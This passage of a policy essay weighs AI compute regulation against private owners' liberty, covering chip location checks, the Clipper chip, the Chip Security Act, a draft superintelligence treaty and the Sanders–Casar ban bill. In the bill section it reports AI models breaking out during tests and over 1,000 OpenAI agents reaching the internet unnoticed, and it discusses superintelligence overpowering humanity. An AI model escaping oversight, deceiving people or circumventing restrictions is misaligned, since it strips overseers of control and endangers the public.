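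These laws don't stop a private person from training a small model or running a downloaded one, though one clause in New York's is carelessly worded. It fines "any person" $1,000 a day for operating a "large frontier model", a term the Act never defines, without a filed statement. Read literally, the clause could cover someone running a downloaded model at home. Only large developers have a duty to file, so a court would almost certainly limit the fine to them too, but the legislature could easily fix the wording.

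Pressure to cover more developers is growing in California. In SB 53, the legislature found that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2024, partly because it applied strict standards based on a model's size, then signed SB 53 a year later. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting recommendations include baseline standards for all AI companies, state power to order an emergency shutdown, and power to cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successors (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

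These recommendations are not law. If the legislature adopted them, it would be choosing to place duties on many more companies, however slowly hardware improved. The shutdown power could also affect home users indirectly. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Writing about earlier proposals in 2024, Ball warned that a duty to keep the ability to shut a model down would probably be impossible to meet if the model ran on users' own machines. If California applied such a duty to open-weight models, their developers might stop releasing them, and home users would lose access to new ones even though no rule covered their own computers.

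## Chips required to serve the state: Clipper and AI chip location checks

The laws in the EU, California and New York place duties on companies, but a government can also require hardware that sends it information about the owner or does not work without permission. In 1993 the United States promoted Clipper, a telephone encryption chip designed to let police decrypt calls. As of December 2026, Congress is close to requiring that exported AI chips include a way to check that nobody has smuggled them to China. Nvidia, whose chips the law would mainly affect, has cited Clipper as a reason to keep such functions out of hardware.

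### How Clipper worked

The White House announced the Clipper chip on 16 April 1993. The National Security Agency (NSA) had designed it to give companies and private citizens strong encryption for phone calls while still allowing police wiretaps. Clipper offered better protection than most people had, except against the government. Its cipher used 80-bit keys, while the government's existing standard used 56 bits, so an eavesdropper would have had to try nearly 17 million times as many keys.

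The police got in through key escrow, an arrangement in which someone other than the user keeps a copy of the key:

1. At the factory, each chip received a serial number and its own secret key. Two government agencies each kept one half of a copy of that key, and neither half revealed anything without the other.
2. When two Clipper phones began a call, they agreed on a fresh key for it. The chip then sent a block of data containing its serial number and the call's key, which it had locked with its own secret key.
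3. The receiving chip checked this block and refused to decrypt the call if the block looked wrong.
4. Police with legal authority for a wiretap unlocked the outer layer of the block with a key common to all Clipper chips, and read the serial number.
5. They obtained the two halves of that chip's secret key from the agencies, combined them, and used the result to unlock the call.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, held one half of each chip's secret key, and a division of the Treasury held the other. Because the key was split, one dishonest official or one burglary was not enough to obtain it. But both agencies belonged to the executive branch, as did the FBI, and no court or private body held a half. The key also never changed, so anyone who obtained it could decrypt every recorded call from that phone.

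### Why Clipper failed

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested a prototype and found a flaw, which he described in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). The receiving chip's check on the access block was so short that a patient user could find a false block that passed it. The user would then keep the government's strong cipher, but the police would recover nothing. The search took about 40 minutes on the prototype, which was too slow for most phone calls but practical for stored messages. The flaw defeated only the access function that the government had added for itself, and did not help outsiders listen in.

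The Clipper chip was already unpopular with buyers. Its use was voluntary, and the government was the main customer for the AT&T phone device that contained it. The NSA kept the cipher secret, so few outside experts could examine it. PGP, a free program released in 1991, encrypted messages without giving anyone a spare key. Foreign buyers had little reason to choose a phone when the U.S. government held the keys. In a 1994 Time/CNN poll, 80 percent of Americans opposed the plan, and it was defunct by 1996.

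Officials had promised that Clipper would stay voluntary. In 1995 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, obtained government papers showing that the FBI and other agencies had privately concluded before the launch that escrow would work only if every encryption product contained it, and that this would take legislation. The government then tried to spread escrow through export licences. From late 1996 it let companies export somewhat stronger encryption if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. In 1997 the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would have banned domestic sales of encryption that didn't give the authorities such access.

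The full House never passed that bill, and in January 2000 the government dropped most of its limits on exporting encryption. People who expect a narrow hardware rule to spread can cite real attempts to expand one, including an effort to turn an export condition into a domestic ban. The attempts failed because buyers, manufacturers and legislators each used their power to refuse.

### Code as speech

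The export limits on encryption also led courts to treat source code, the form of a program that people write and read, as speech. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department classed it as a munition and told him he needed an arms export licence to publish it. Bernstein sued in 1995. The next year a federal judge in California ruled first that source code is speech, and then that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before publishing).

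A Ninth Circuit panel agreed in 1999, by two votes to one. It relied on the fact that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, and did not decide whether the compiled code that a machine runs is also protected. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. The *Bernstein* opinion is therefore well known but not binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit held that the government may still regulate what code does, even if the code also expresses something.

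These cases help a researcher who wants to publish a training method. They help the developer of an open-weight model less clearly, because nobody can read billions of parameters as they would read a program. They do very little for a chip's owner, because a location check doesn't stop anyone from publishing. A manufacturer that objected to writing the location-check software would need something like Lu's argument that requiring decryption tools is compelled speech, which is weaker for code that only responds to a timing signal.

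### Doctorow's argument about general-purpose computers

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights campaigner, made a broader case against controls inside computers in a 2011 talk, *The Coming War on General Computation*. A general-purpose computer can run any program, and nobody knows how to make one that runs every program except the one a government or record company dislikes. The closest substitute is to add software that watches what the owner does and blocks the forbidden program. The owner would remove that software if possible, so its makers have to hide it and stop the owner from switching it off. Doctorow therefore expects every such restriction to end up as spyware.

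His best example was the copy-protection software that Sony BMG's music CDs secretly installed on customers' computers in 2005. The software hid its own files, and virus writers soon used it to hide their viruses.

Nvidia later tried a milder restriction on gaming cards. In 2021 it sold the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected the calculations used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and roughly halved their speed. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit, and by 2022 miners, who had money at stake, had software that bypassed it on other cards. The limiter sent no reports to anyone, so it was not spyware in the usual sense, but it did have to check for one kind of program.

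Doctorow's argument is strongest against rules about programs, such as a ban on training a certain kind of model. It is weaker against rules about where a chip is, how fast it runs or how many others it can connect to, because a chip can enforce these without identifying the programs it runs. Part of the argument still applies to all these rules, though. A location check, for example, is reliable only if the chip holds a secret its owner cannot copy and runs software its owner cannot change.

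### Locating a chip by signal delay

Location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took:

**maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2**

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a signal takes 1 millisecond to reach the chip and return, the chip is at most 100 km away. Some radio links carry signals at nearly the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would allow 150 km. Slow equipment along the route only makes the chip seem farther away than it is.

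Export controls require only a chip's approximate location. Hainan, the nearest large part of China to Singapore, is almost 2,000 km away. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 12 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,800 km away, even if the signals travel at the speed of light. That rules out Hainan and the mainland beyond it. A chip in a Singapore data centre should easily reply in time.

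*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The H100 already has a protected area that could hold the key and sign the replies.

The exchange shows that a chip with a particular key was within a certain distance of the server at a certain time. It also gives the server a network address and, if the checks are frequent, a record of when the chip was switched on. It reveals nothing about the model, the data, the prompts or who is using the chip. If a Chinese company rented an H100 in Malaysia over the internet, the chip would pass every check because it is in Malaysia.

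To make a smuggled chip look nearby, its owner has to extract the chip's key and put it in a device close to the server. Researchers have repeatedly broken comparable protected areas in Intel's processors, so this is a serious possibility for a government laboratory, though doing it for thousands of chips would be much harder. It is easier for a smuggler to disconnect the chip from the internet. The server then gets no reply, and somebody has to find out whether the chip is in China, under repair or in a secure building with no outside connection.

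Chips that don't respond to location checks create pressure for a stronger mechanism. One proposal in the taxonomy, region locking, would disable a chip whose location nobody can verify. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise mentions deactivating chips found in countries under export controls. Adding deactivation would move location checks from the lowest rung of the ladder of intrusion, counting chips, to the highest, controlling whether they run.

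### Meters, switches and sealed proofs

The taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms for readiness. "Near-term" means that engineers could build the mechanism without fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means that it looks technically possible but has no working prototype. The ratings for the main on-chip functions are:

| Mechanism | What an outsider learns or controls | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Location check by signal delay, in software | Roughly where the chip is | Near-term |
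| Location check in tamper-resistant hardware | The same, with less risk of forgery | Requires R&D |
| Usage metering on the chip | How many operations it has performed | Requires R&D |
| Attestation of a job | Whether one stated fact about the job is true | Requires R&D |
| Built-in off-switch | Whether the chip works | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowdown or shut-off | Whether the chip works, and how fast | Requires R&D; politically speculative |

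A usage meter would count the operations a chip performs. The H100 already has counters that engineers use to measure performance, but they were not designed to resist a dishonest owner, who can reach them through the chip's software. A more secure design by James Petrie would spread up to 10,000 small security blocks across a chip. Each would contain about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would total 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion. Each block would hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. The chip would fail when the allowance ran out, so whoever issues the allowance could also turn the chip off.

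Under a gentler shut-off scheme, a chip whose licence had expired would slow to 1 percent of its normal speed. There is a commercial precedent, since Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock. A harsher design would destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses if anyone opened its enclosure. According to the taxonomy, the main objection to remote shut-off is political, because many states would refuse to depend on hardware that another government can disable. Requiring several governments to agree before a chip is shut off would reduce each government's power over it, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail. Some plans for an international deal, including the AI 2040 plan, would nonetheless put shut-off devices in data centres.

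Privacy-preserving attestation is the most attractive of these functions for anyone worried about surveillance. It would use confidential computing to prove a single fact to the regulator, for example that a training run stayed below 10^26 operations. O'Gara and colleagues also propose letting auditors evaluate a model this way without seeing its parameters. In H100-generation chips, however, the protected area covers one chip at a time, and a frontier training run uses thousands.

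The taxonomy cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip functions, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. Even if work began now, these functions would not be widespread until 2032 to 2034. Governments that want to act sooner can use location checks, inspections and cloud providers' records. The function that would best protect users from a prying regulator is not among these options, which is a reason to fund research on it before anyone writes a law that depends on it.

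O'Gara and colleagues favour developing these tools but warn that careless designs could give governments a new means of surveillance and suppress legitimate activity. They argue for building them as options, because chips take years to design and nobody can predict which policies will be needed. A civil libertarian could see that option as a reason not to build them, because once the function is in the hardware, a future government needs only to decide to use it.

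### What the Chip Security Act would require

The case for locating exported chips rests on evidence of smuggling, which has grown stronger. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence that chips were being diverted. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

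Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports. By 9 December the Act was not yet law, but it was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was expected to pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

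The text that Huizenga (2026) offered in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a June proposal to add the Act to the defence bill, gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered product that goes abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the product. It need not be in the chip. Commerce could accept any of these:

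- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- periodic statements from a US-headquartered company, or another entity that Commerce trusts, that all the chips are accounted for;
- location checks by signals to a landmark server, using software or firmware;
- other methods, or combinations of methods, that Commerce finds convincing.

Commerce could also keep a record of where each exported product is and who uses it, and require designers, sellers and distributors to supply the information. It could make exporters report chips whose location they cannot confirm. The Act extends the existing export law's confidentiality rule to this information, but it does not limit how long Commerce may keep the record, and the Act itself has no expiry date.

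Several of the Act's limits establish that the Secretary of Commerce need not take certain measures, but they do not ban those measures. Nothing in the Act "may be construed to direct the Secretary" to take measures that include kill switches, geofencing (disabling a chip outside a permitted area), physical changes to hardware for location checks, and requirements for chips in the United States. Two years after enactment, Commerce must begin annual reviews of possible enhancements, including methods to prevent "unauthorized use", and may then require them on exports. A court might infer from the list that Congress did not want kill switches, but the wording leaves room for a Secretary to argue otherwise.

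The exclusion of consumer hardware is firmer because it is part of the definition of a covered product. Chips that are not "designed or marketed" for data centres fall outside the Act, and the Secretary must keep updating the definition to keep them excluded. The core requirement also applies only to products sent abroad or transferred within a foreign country, so the June text places no duty on a person who buys a gaming card in Ohio or a company that buys 100,000 AI chips for a data centre there.

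Some supporters want a stricter bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that buyers could move chips before a scheduled audit, and that the deadline for security mechanisms is now a year, up from 180 days in the original version. Rehman also wants the record of locations and users to be compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify an international treaty on AI. That would be a second purpose for information collected to catch smugglers, and the June text would not require Commerce to ask Congress first.

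### The January 2026 export rule

The Commerce Department already sets export conditions that require no new function in the chip. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain AI chips bound for China, including Nvidia's H200, and began reviewing applications case by case. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export to confirm that they are no more powerful than the rule allows. The buyer must check its customers to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

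The test leaves nothing in the hardware that someone could later misuse or extend to other owners. The customer check covers remote users, whom location checks miss and who can do as much with a chip as its owner can. But it intrudes more on privacy than a location signal does, because a Chinese company that rents out the chips has to know who its users are. Keeping controls out of the chip therefore does not by itself protect privacy.

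The January rule may change. The AI Overwatch Act, part of the same defence bill, would block sales of more powerful Blackwell-generation chips to China for at least 18 months, according to The Business Times.

### Objections from Nvidia and China

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain and supply documents about alleged backdoors in the H20, a weaker AI chip that the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and American experts' claims that the technology for tracking and remote shut-off was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor.

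Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, then argued in an essay, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), that a hidden control in a chip is a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states would try to use, and gave Clipper as the example. He distinguished such controls from a phone's remote-wipe function, which the owner chooses and can turn off.

This is a strong argument against a kill switch. Hospitals, banks and laboratories run on the same chips as AI developers, and one stolen signing key could stop all of them at once. The argument is much weaker against a location check by signal delay, which gives nobody a way to enter the chip or change what it does. Reber's essay treats all these proposals as one danger. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, raised a different objection in March 2026, calling the Act's tracking requirements "new,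 untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could do location checks. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, adds that Nvidia had not responded to requests to confirm his account. In December 2025 Nvidia announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Customers can use it to monitor their chips across several data centres, and it could indicate which country a chip is in. The tool meets Reber's test of choice because the customer runs it for its own benefit, but its existence makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible.

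China's complaint resembles the objections of foreign customers who rejected Clipper. A buyer in Shanghai cannot easily verify that an American chip contains only a location check, and has reason to suspect other hidden functions once American law requires any such feature. The effect on friendlier countries is less certain. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, argues that location checks would let American companies export more, because Washington could stop smuggling without restricting whole regions. O'Gara and colleagues make a similar point about third countries, though they think the government would need extremely high confidence in the technology before relaxing existing controls.

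### Is a location check a Clipper for AI?

| | Clipper | Location check under the June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the device | Anyone who buys a secure phone | Mostly companies that run data centres abroad |
| What it exposes | Everything said on a call | Approximate location; the end-user's name, if Commerce keeps the record |
| Whether it is compulsory | No | Some check is compulsory for exports, but Commerce may accept audits instead |
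| What a thief could do with the keys | Listen to calls, including old recordings | Forge a chip's location, or find out where chips are |
| Private devices | The intended market | Outside the definition of a covered product |

The location check exposes far less than Clipper, which gave the government a way to hear private conversations, because a timing signal carries no content. A remote shut-off is much closer to Clipper, as is any system that examines a job on the government's behalf and keeps a key to its contents. A well-designed attestation system would avoid the second problem because it would have no spare key for officials to use.

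However, the location check is harder to avoid than Clipper, which collapsed because customers could buy something else. A foreign data centre that wants Nvidia's newest chips would have to accept whatever mechanism Commerce chose or buy weaker chips from a Chinese supplier. Buyers' ability to refuse would therefore be a weaker safeguard than in the 1990s, so the legal limits on the mechanism matter more.

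The harm from a break-in would also differ in scale. Someone who stole both halves of Clipper's escrowed keys could have listened to every phone that used the chip. A stolen register of AI chips would help thieves, competitors and perhaps an enemy choosing targets, although satellite images already reveal the largest sites. Forged locations would help smugglers and put the government back where it is now. A compromised software-update key would do the most harm, because an attacker could use it to install other functions. Nvidia already holds such keys, so the location check would not create this danger, but a compulsory update system would give hostile states another reason to target the keys.

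Extending the check to consumer chips would be technically easier than many supporters suggest. The Ethereum limiter shows that a manufacturer can put a restriction into a gaming card. Nvidia could deliver a simple location check through a driver, though a version that resisted tampering by a determined owner would probably need new hardware. O'Gara and colleagues also mention a commercial motive. Some customers have connected large numbers of gaming cards to train AI in breach of Nvidia's terms, and monitoring would help the company stop customers from using its cheap products in place of its expensive ones. Nvidia could begin such monitoring without a government order, and a government could later demand the results.

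In October 2023, new export limits on sales to China covered the RTX 4090, then Nvidia's best gaming card, and the company made a slower version for Chinese customers. As with the Power Mac G4, the rule restricted exports but did not restrict American owners. The June text of the Chip Security Act would not require a location check in such a card, because Nvidia designs and markets it for gamers. That exemption depends on a definition that Congress can change, and on how officials classify a card that people buy for both games and AI.

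The same signal would be much more intrusive in a home. A data centre has a known address and usually belongs to a company, but a gaming computer's location is roughly its owner's, and a laptop's location over a month shows where a person has been. In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court protected phone location records under the Fourth Amendment for that reason. A timing check accurate only to 100 km would be less precise than phone records, but it would still show that someone had left the country, and the network address sent with each reply could narrow the location much further.

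## A draft treaty and a US bill to halt superintelligence

Unlike the Chip Security Act, two other proposals would restrict what Americans own or run at home. Both aim to prevent artificial superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at practically every mental task. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building such systems, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress on 23 September 2026.

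Neither the draft treaty nor the US bill is close to becoming law. The treaty proposal concedes that governments lack the political will for it, and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The treaty would restrict hardware, training and research, while the bill's broadest ban depends on a model's capabilities, regardless of the hardware it runs on.

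### The treaty's limits on training, chips and research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's reporting threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could continue to use existing AI models.

The hardware limit is 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Any larger cluster would have to be in a monitored facility. The authors see no clear line between AI chips and other processors, so they count the total capacity of any chips that someone could set up for AI. A cluster of more than about 80 of today's best gaming cards would therefore exceed the limit.

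The limit of 16 is a compromise. Individuals very rarely own that much hardware, so few would break the rule by accident. But a much higher limit would make it easier to train a dangerous model across several clusters, each just below the limit. The definition also refers to 25-gigabit-per-second links between machines, which are faster than internet connections outside data centres.

To find existing chips, governments would combine sales records, compulsory reports, intelligence, power consumption data and tips from whistleblowers. They could also demand "challenge inspections" of suspected sites. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips in monitored facilities. The paper suggests that tamper-resistant functions on the chips could later distinguish training from inference, so that inspectors can intrude less. According to the paper, remote checks aren't good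 enough yet, partly because an owner could refuse to update a chip's software.

The treaty's limits on research go further than any compute rule described so far, because they would apply even to people who own no chips. The treaty would prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, with exceptions for safe, narrow uses such as self-driving cars. The paper estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the prohibited research. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering. In the United States, a ban on publishing a training method would also have to contend with the court decisions that treat source code as speech.

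Inspectors would check that permitted medium-sized runs used only approved methods, such as those on a fixed list, and contained no new algorithms. They would probably have to examine the code to do this, so the treaty would reach the content rung of the ladder as well as the four others.

### Two governments and a movable threshold

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty. A technical body would propose changes to the definitions and safeguards, and either country could veto its decisions. Article III separately provides for time-sensitive changes to the FLOP thresholds, the cluster limit and the boundaries of forbidden research. These rules determine whether the treaty covers a private owner, and they could change without renegotiation by all its members.

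The draft treaty has few decision-makers so that the coalition can respond quickly. The paper describes its numbers as best guesses that need further study. But this arrangement protects a private owner much less than California's, where lowering the threshold takes a public vote in the legislature. A laboratory in Brazil or Kenya could lose the right to run its own machines because of a decision its government had no vote on. If a country refused to join, the coalition would try to deny it all AI chips, and could move from sanctions to disrupting its AI projects.

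The treaty has no expiry date and is meant to last until the danger has passed, potentially for decades. Suggested conditions for lifting it include a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The council's two members would presumably have to agree that the conditions had been met, since its decisions require consensus.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds a strict presumption that any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits is an attempt to create superintelligence. Someone who exceeded a limit while training a translation program would therefore start out accused of that, a far more serious charge than lacking a permit.

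### The Sanders–Casar bill

In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sanders's Senate office, Sanders and Casar cite the break-ins by AI models during tests and a July 2026 incident at OpenAI as reasons for their proposal. In the OpenAI incident, more than 1,000 AI agents got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. The sponsors also note that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind.

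*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence in two ways, as a system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or as one that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released before the bill, also included systems that only match people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's best models arguably meet that broader description.

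The bill would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also immediately pause work on "advanced" systems, which a summary of the bill defines as those trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Because the pause has no fixed end date, Congress could prolong it indefinitely by refusing to fund the department, or a president could do so by leaving its posts empty.

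After the pause, Stan reports, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would also have to submit plans before they began and get approval before releasing a model to the public. Individuals who broke the prohibitions could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", presumably dissolution. Sanders and Casar compare these penalties to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

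The bill's endorsers include employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". ITIF (2026) objected that a ban would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and lower costs for families. Those losses would be real, but ITIF does not estimate how many of these benefits need models more capable than today's, and existing models can still deliver much of what it describes.

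### Would the bill criminalise today's AI?

A separate provision, which has drawn the sharpest criticism, would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first as "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The others include the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call also lists the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

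Reason argues that the ban would cover models already in use. Its best evidence comes from the bill's sponsors, who said in a September press release that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". If both statements are true, leading developers already have systems that the bill would forbid. The criminal penalties also apply to reckless violations, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that the owner meant to break the law.

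Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he is excited about AI's potential for medicine. This is a fair answer about the pause, which has a threshold of 10^25 operations, but it does not address the objection to the ban on precursors, which depends on a model's abilities and could cover small models as well as large ones. The sponsors might accept part of that objection, since they consider today's frontier models dangerous, but this would not explain why the ban on possession should extend to everyone who has a copy.

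Reason's objection to banning systems for what they could do, rather than for harm they have done, is weaker. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* points out that a rule against an extinction-level disaster is useless if it applies only afterwards. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most tasks.) Product safety and export laws already regulate risky conditions before anyone is hurt. But the same essay insists on crisp thresholds, and says nuclear treaties succeeded by banning concrete precursors. The terms "greatly accelerate" and "deceive" leave far more to a prosecutor's judgement than a limit on uranium enrichment, which an inspector can measure.

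In November, Casar said he wanted a "skinny bill" that dealt only with recursive self-improvement, or AI that repeatedly designs better AI. He thought it might attract some Republican support. A narrower bill could leave out deceiving humans, a trait many chatbots might have. It would still need to define recursive self-improvement, a term the current bill uses once without defining, according to Reason.

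### What owners of 8, 16 and 100 chips would have to do

The table shows how long a person or laboratory with 8, 16 or 100 H100s would take to reach the compute thresholds in the two texts. It assumes that each chip runs at 8-bit precision and half its top speed, which gives about 10^15 useful operations per second. At 16-bit precision and 40 percent of top speed, reaching them would take two and a half times as long.

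| Chips | 10^22 FLOP (treaty: approval needed) | 10^24 FLOP (treaty: prohibited above) | 10^25 FLOP (bill: paused) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14 days | 4 years | 40 years |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 20 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | 3 years |

Under the treaty, the owner of 8 chips could keep them at home and run existing models on them. The coalition would track new AI chips from the factory, so officials might know about the purchase, but the cluster would be too small to need monitoring. The owner could also train small models without permission, but any single run longer than two weeks would need approval and monitoring. The treaty's ban on certain research would apply at any scale.

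Monitoring would apply only to clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, so an owner of 16 H100 chips would be exactly at the limit. Adding one good gaming card would bring the cluster to about 16.2 and subject all of it to monitoring. The owner would need approval for a run longer than a week.

The owner of 100 chips, worth about $3 million at the same prices, would have to put them in a monitored facility and give inspectors access. A university might persuade the authorities to monitor its own machine room. A private person would more likely have to move the chips, sell some, or split them into seven smaller clusters in different places. Inspectors might well treat splitting them as evasion. Training runs longer than about a day would need approval, and runs longer than four months would be illegal.

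The bill has no hardware limit, and none of these owners would soon reach its threshold of 10^25 operations by training a model from scratch. They might cross it by modifying someone else's model, if the department counted the computation used to train the original, as California does. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times the threshold to train, so even a small modification to it could then count as work on an advanced system.

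The ban on precursor traits would apply equally to all three owners and to anyone with a single gaming card. Owners would have to delete any downloaded model that could help design a chemical weapon or substantially speed up AI research. Someone who had read about these abilities and kept the model anyway might be reckless. The ban would be hard to enforce against private individuals, because the planned department would monitor frontier systems and would have no routine way to know what was on a private disk. But when many people unknowingly break a law, officials can choose whom to prosecute, and that power endangers liberty even if they rarely use it.

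A wealthy hobbyist with 100 chips and no interest in chatbots would therefore have much more to fear from the treaty than from the bill, while a student with an old gaming card and a capable open-weight model would have more to fear from the bill.

### The argument from a single irreversible failure

The case for the draft treaty rests on two claims. A superintelligence that pursued the wrong goals could permanently overpower humanity, so its makers would have no chance to learn from the mistake. And if anyone built one, in any country, everyone else would suffer the consequences. Ordinary law tolerates some violations because most crimes do limited damage, but by this reasoning no one can be allowed to build a superintelligence even once.

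This argument leads to such broad controls because small risks add up across organisations and years. Suppose 20 organisations could build a superintelligence, and the controls on each leave it a 1 percent chance of succeeding in any given year. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds within 20 years is 1 − 0.99^400, or about 98 percent. The more people have the necessary hardware, the more reliable the controls on each of them must be, so a government following this argument has a strong reason to stop the capability from reaching homes.

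The same reasoning suggests that the bill would not be enough on its own. The treaty's drafters estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint halt by the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek one, but Americans who violated the pause would face prison sentences from the start, whether or not other countries agreed to stop.

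The strength of the argument depends mainly on how likely the catastrophe is. The paper calls even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, and cites a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38 percent of whom put at least a 10 percent chance on an outcome as bad as extinction. The survey is good evidence that the worry is respectable, but much weaker evidence for the number itself, because there are no past superintelligences to check such estimates against. A government would also need to know how much a treaty would reduce the risk, which the survey did not cover.

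The controls could themselves cause an irreversible disaster. Whoever controlled the world's computing power could use it to suppress opponents and stay in office, and under this treaty the US and Chinese governments would be the first to hold that power. The authors recognise that AI itself could help a police state to concentrate power, but they rank that danger below extinction because humanity would probably survive it. Critics reply that a permanent dictatorship with modern surveillance might cause so much suffering that survival would be little comfort. They add that this is a bad time to build the tools for such a dictatorship, because many democracies are weakening.

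### Why chips are harder to control than uranium

The draft treaty borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 members and combines limits on weapons with access to peaceful technology. Critics argue that the comparison fails because uranium and computer chips have different uses. Apart from bombs, uranium is mainly used to generate electricity. Inspectors can monitor the uranium at a power station without monitoring the millions of people who use the electricity, because access to electricity doesn't give them the means to build a nuclear bomb.

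AI chips are general-purpose machines that can run both dangerous and harmless jobs. To know whether a chip is training a forbidden model, inspectors have to learn something about what its users are doing. Critics of controls on this scale say that no known technique can identify only the excessively risky jobs without intruding on the privacy and freedom of people who have done nothing dangerous. Some of these critics still accept narrower measures, such as export controls and customer identity checks, because less severe controls intrude less.

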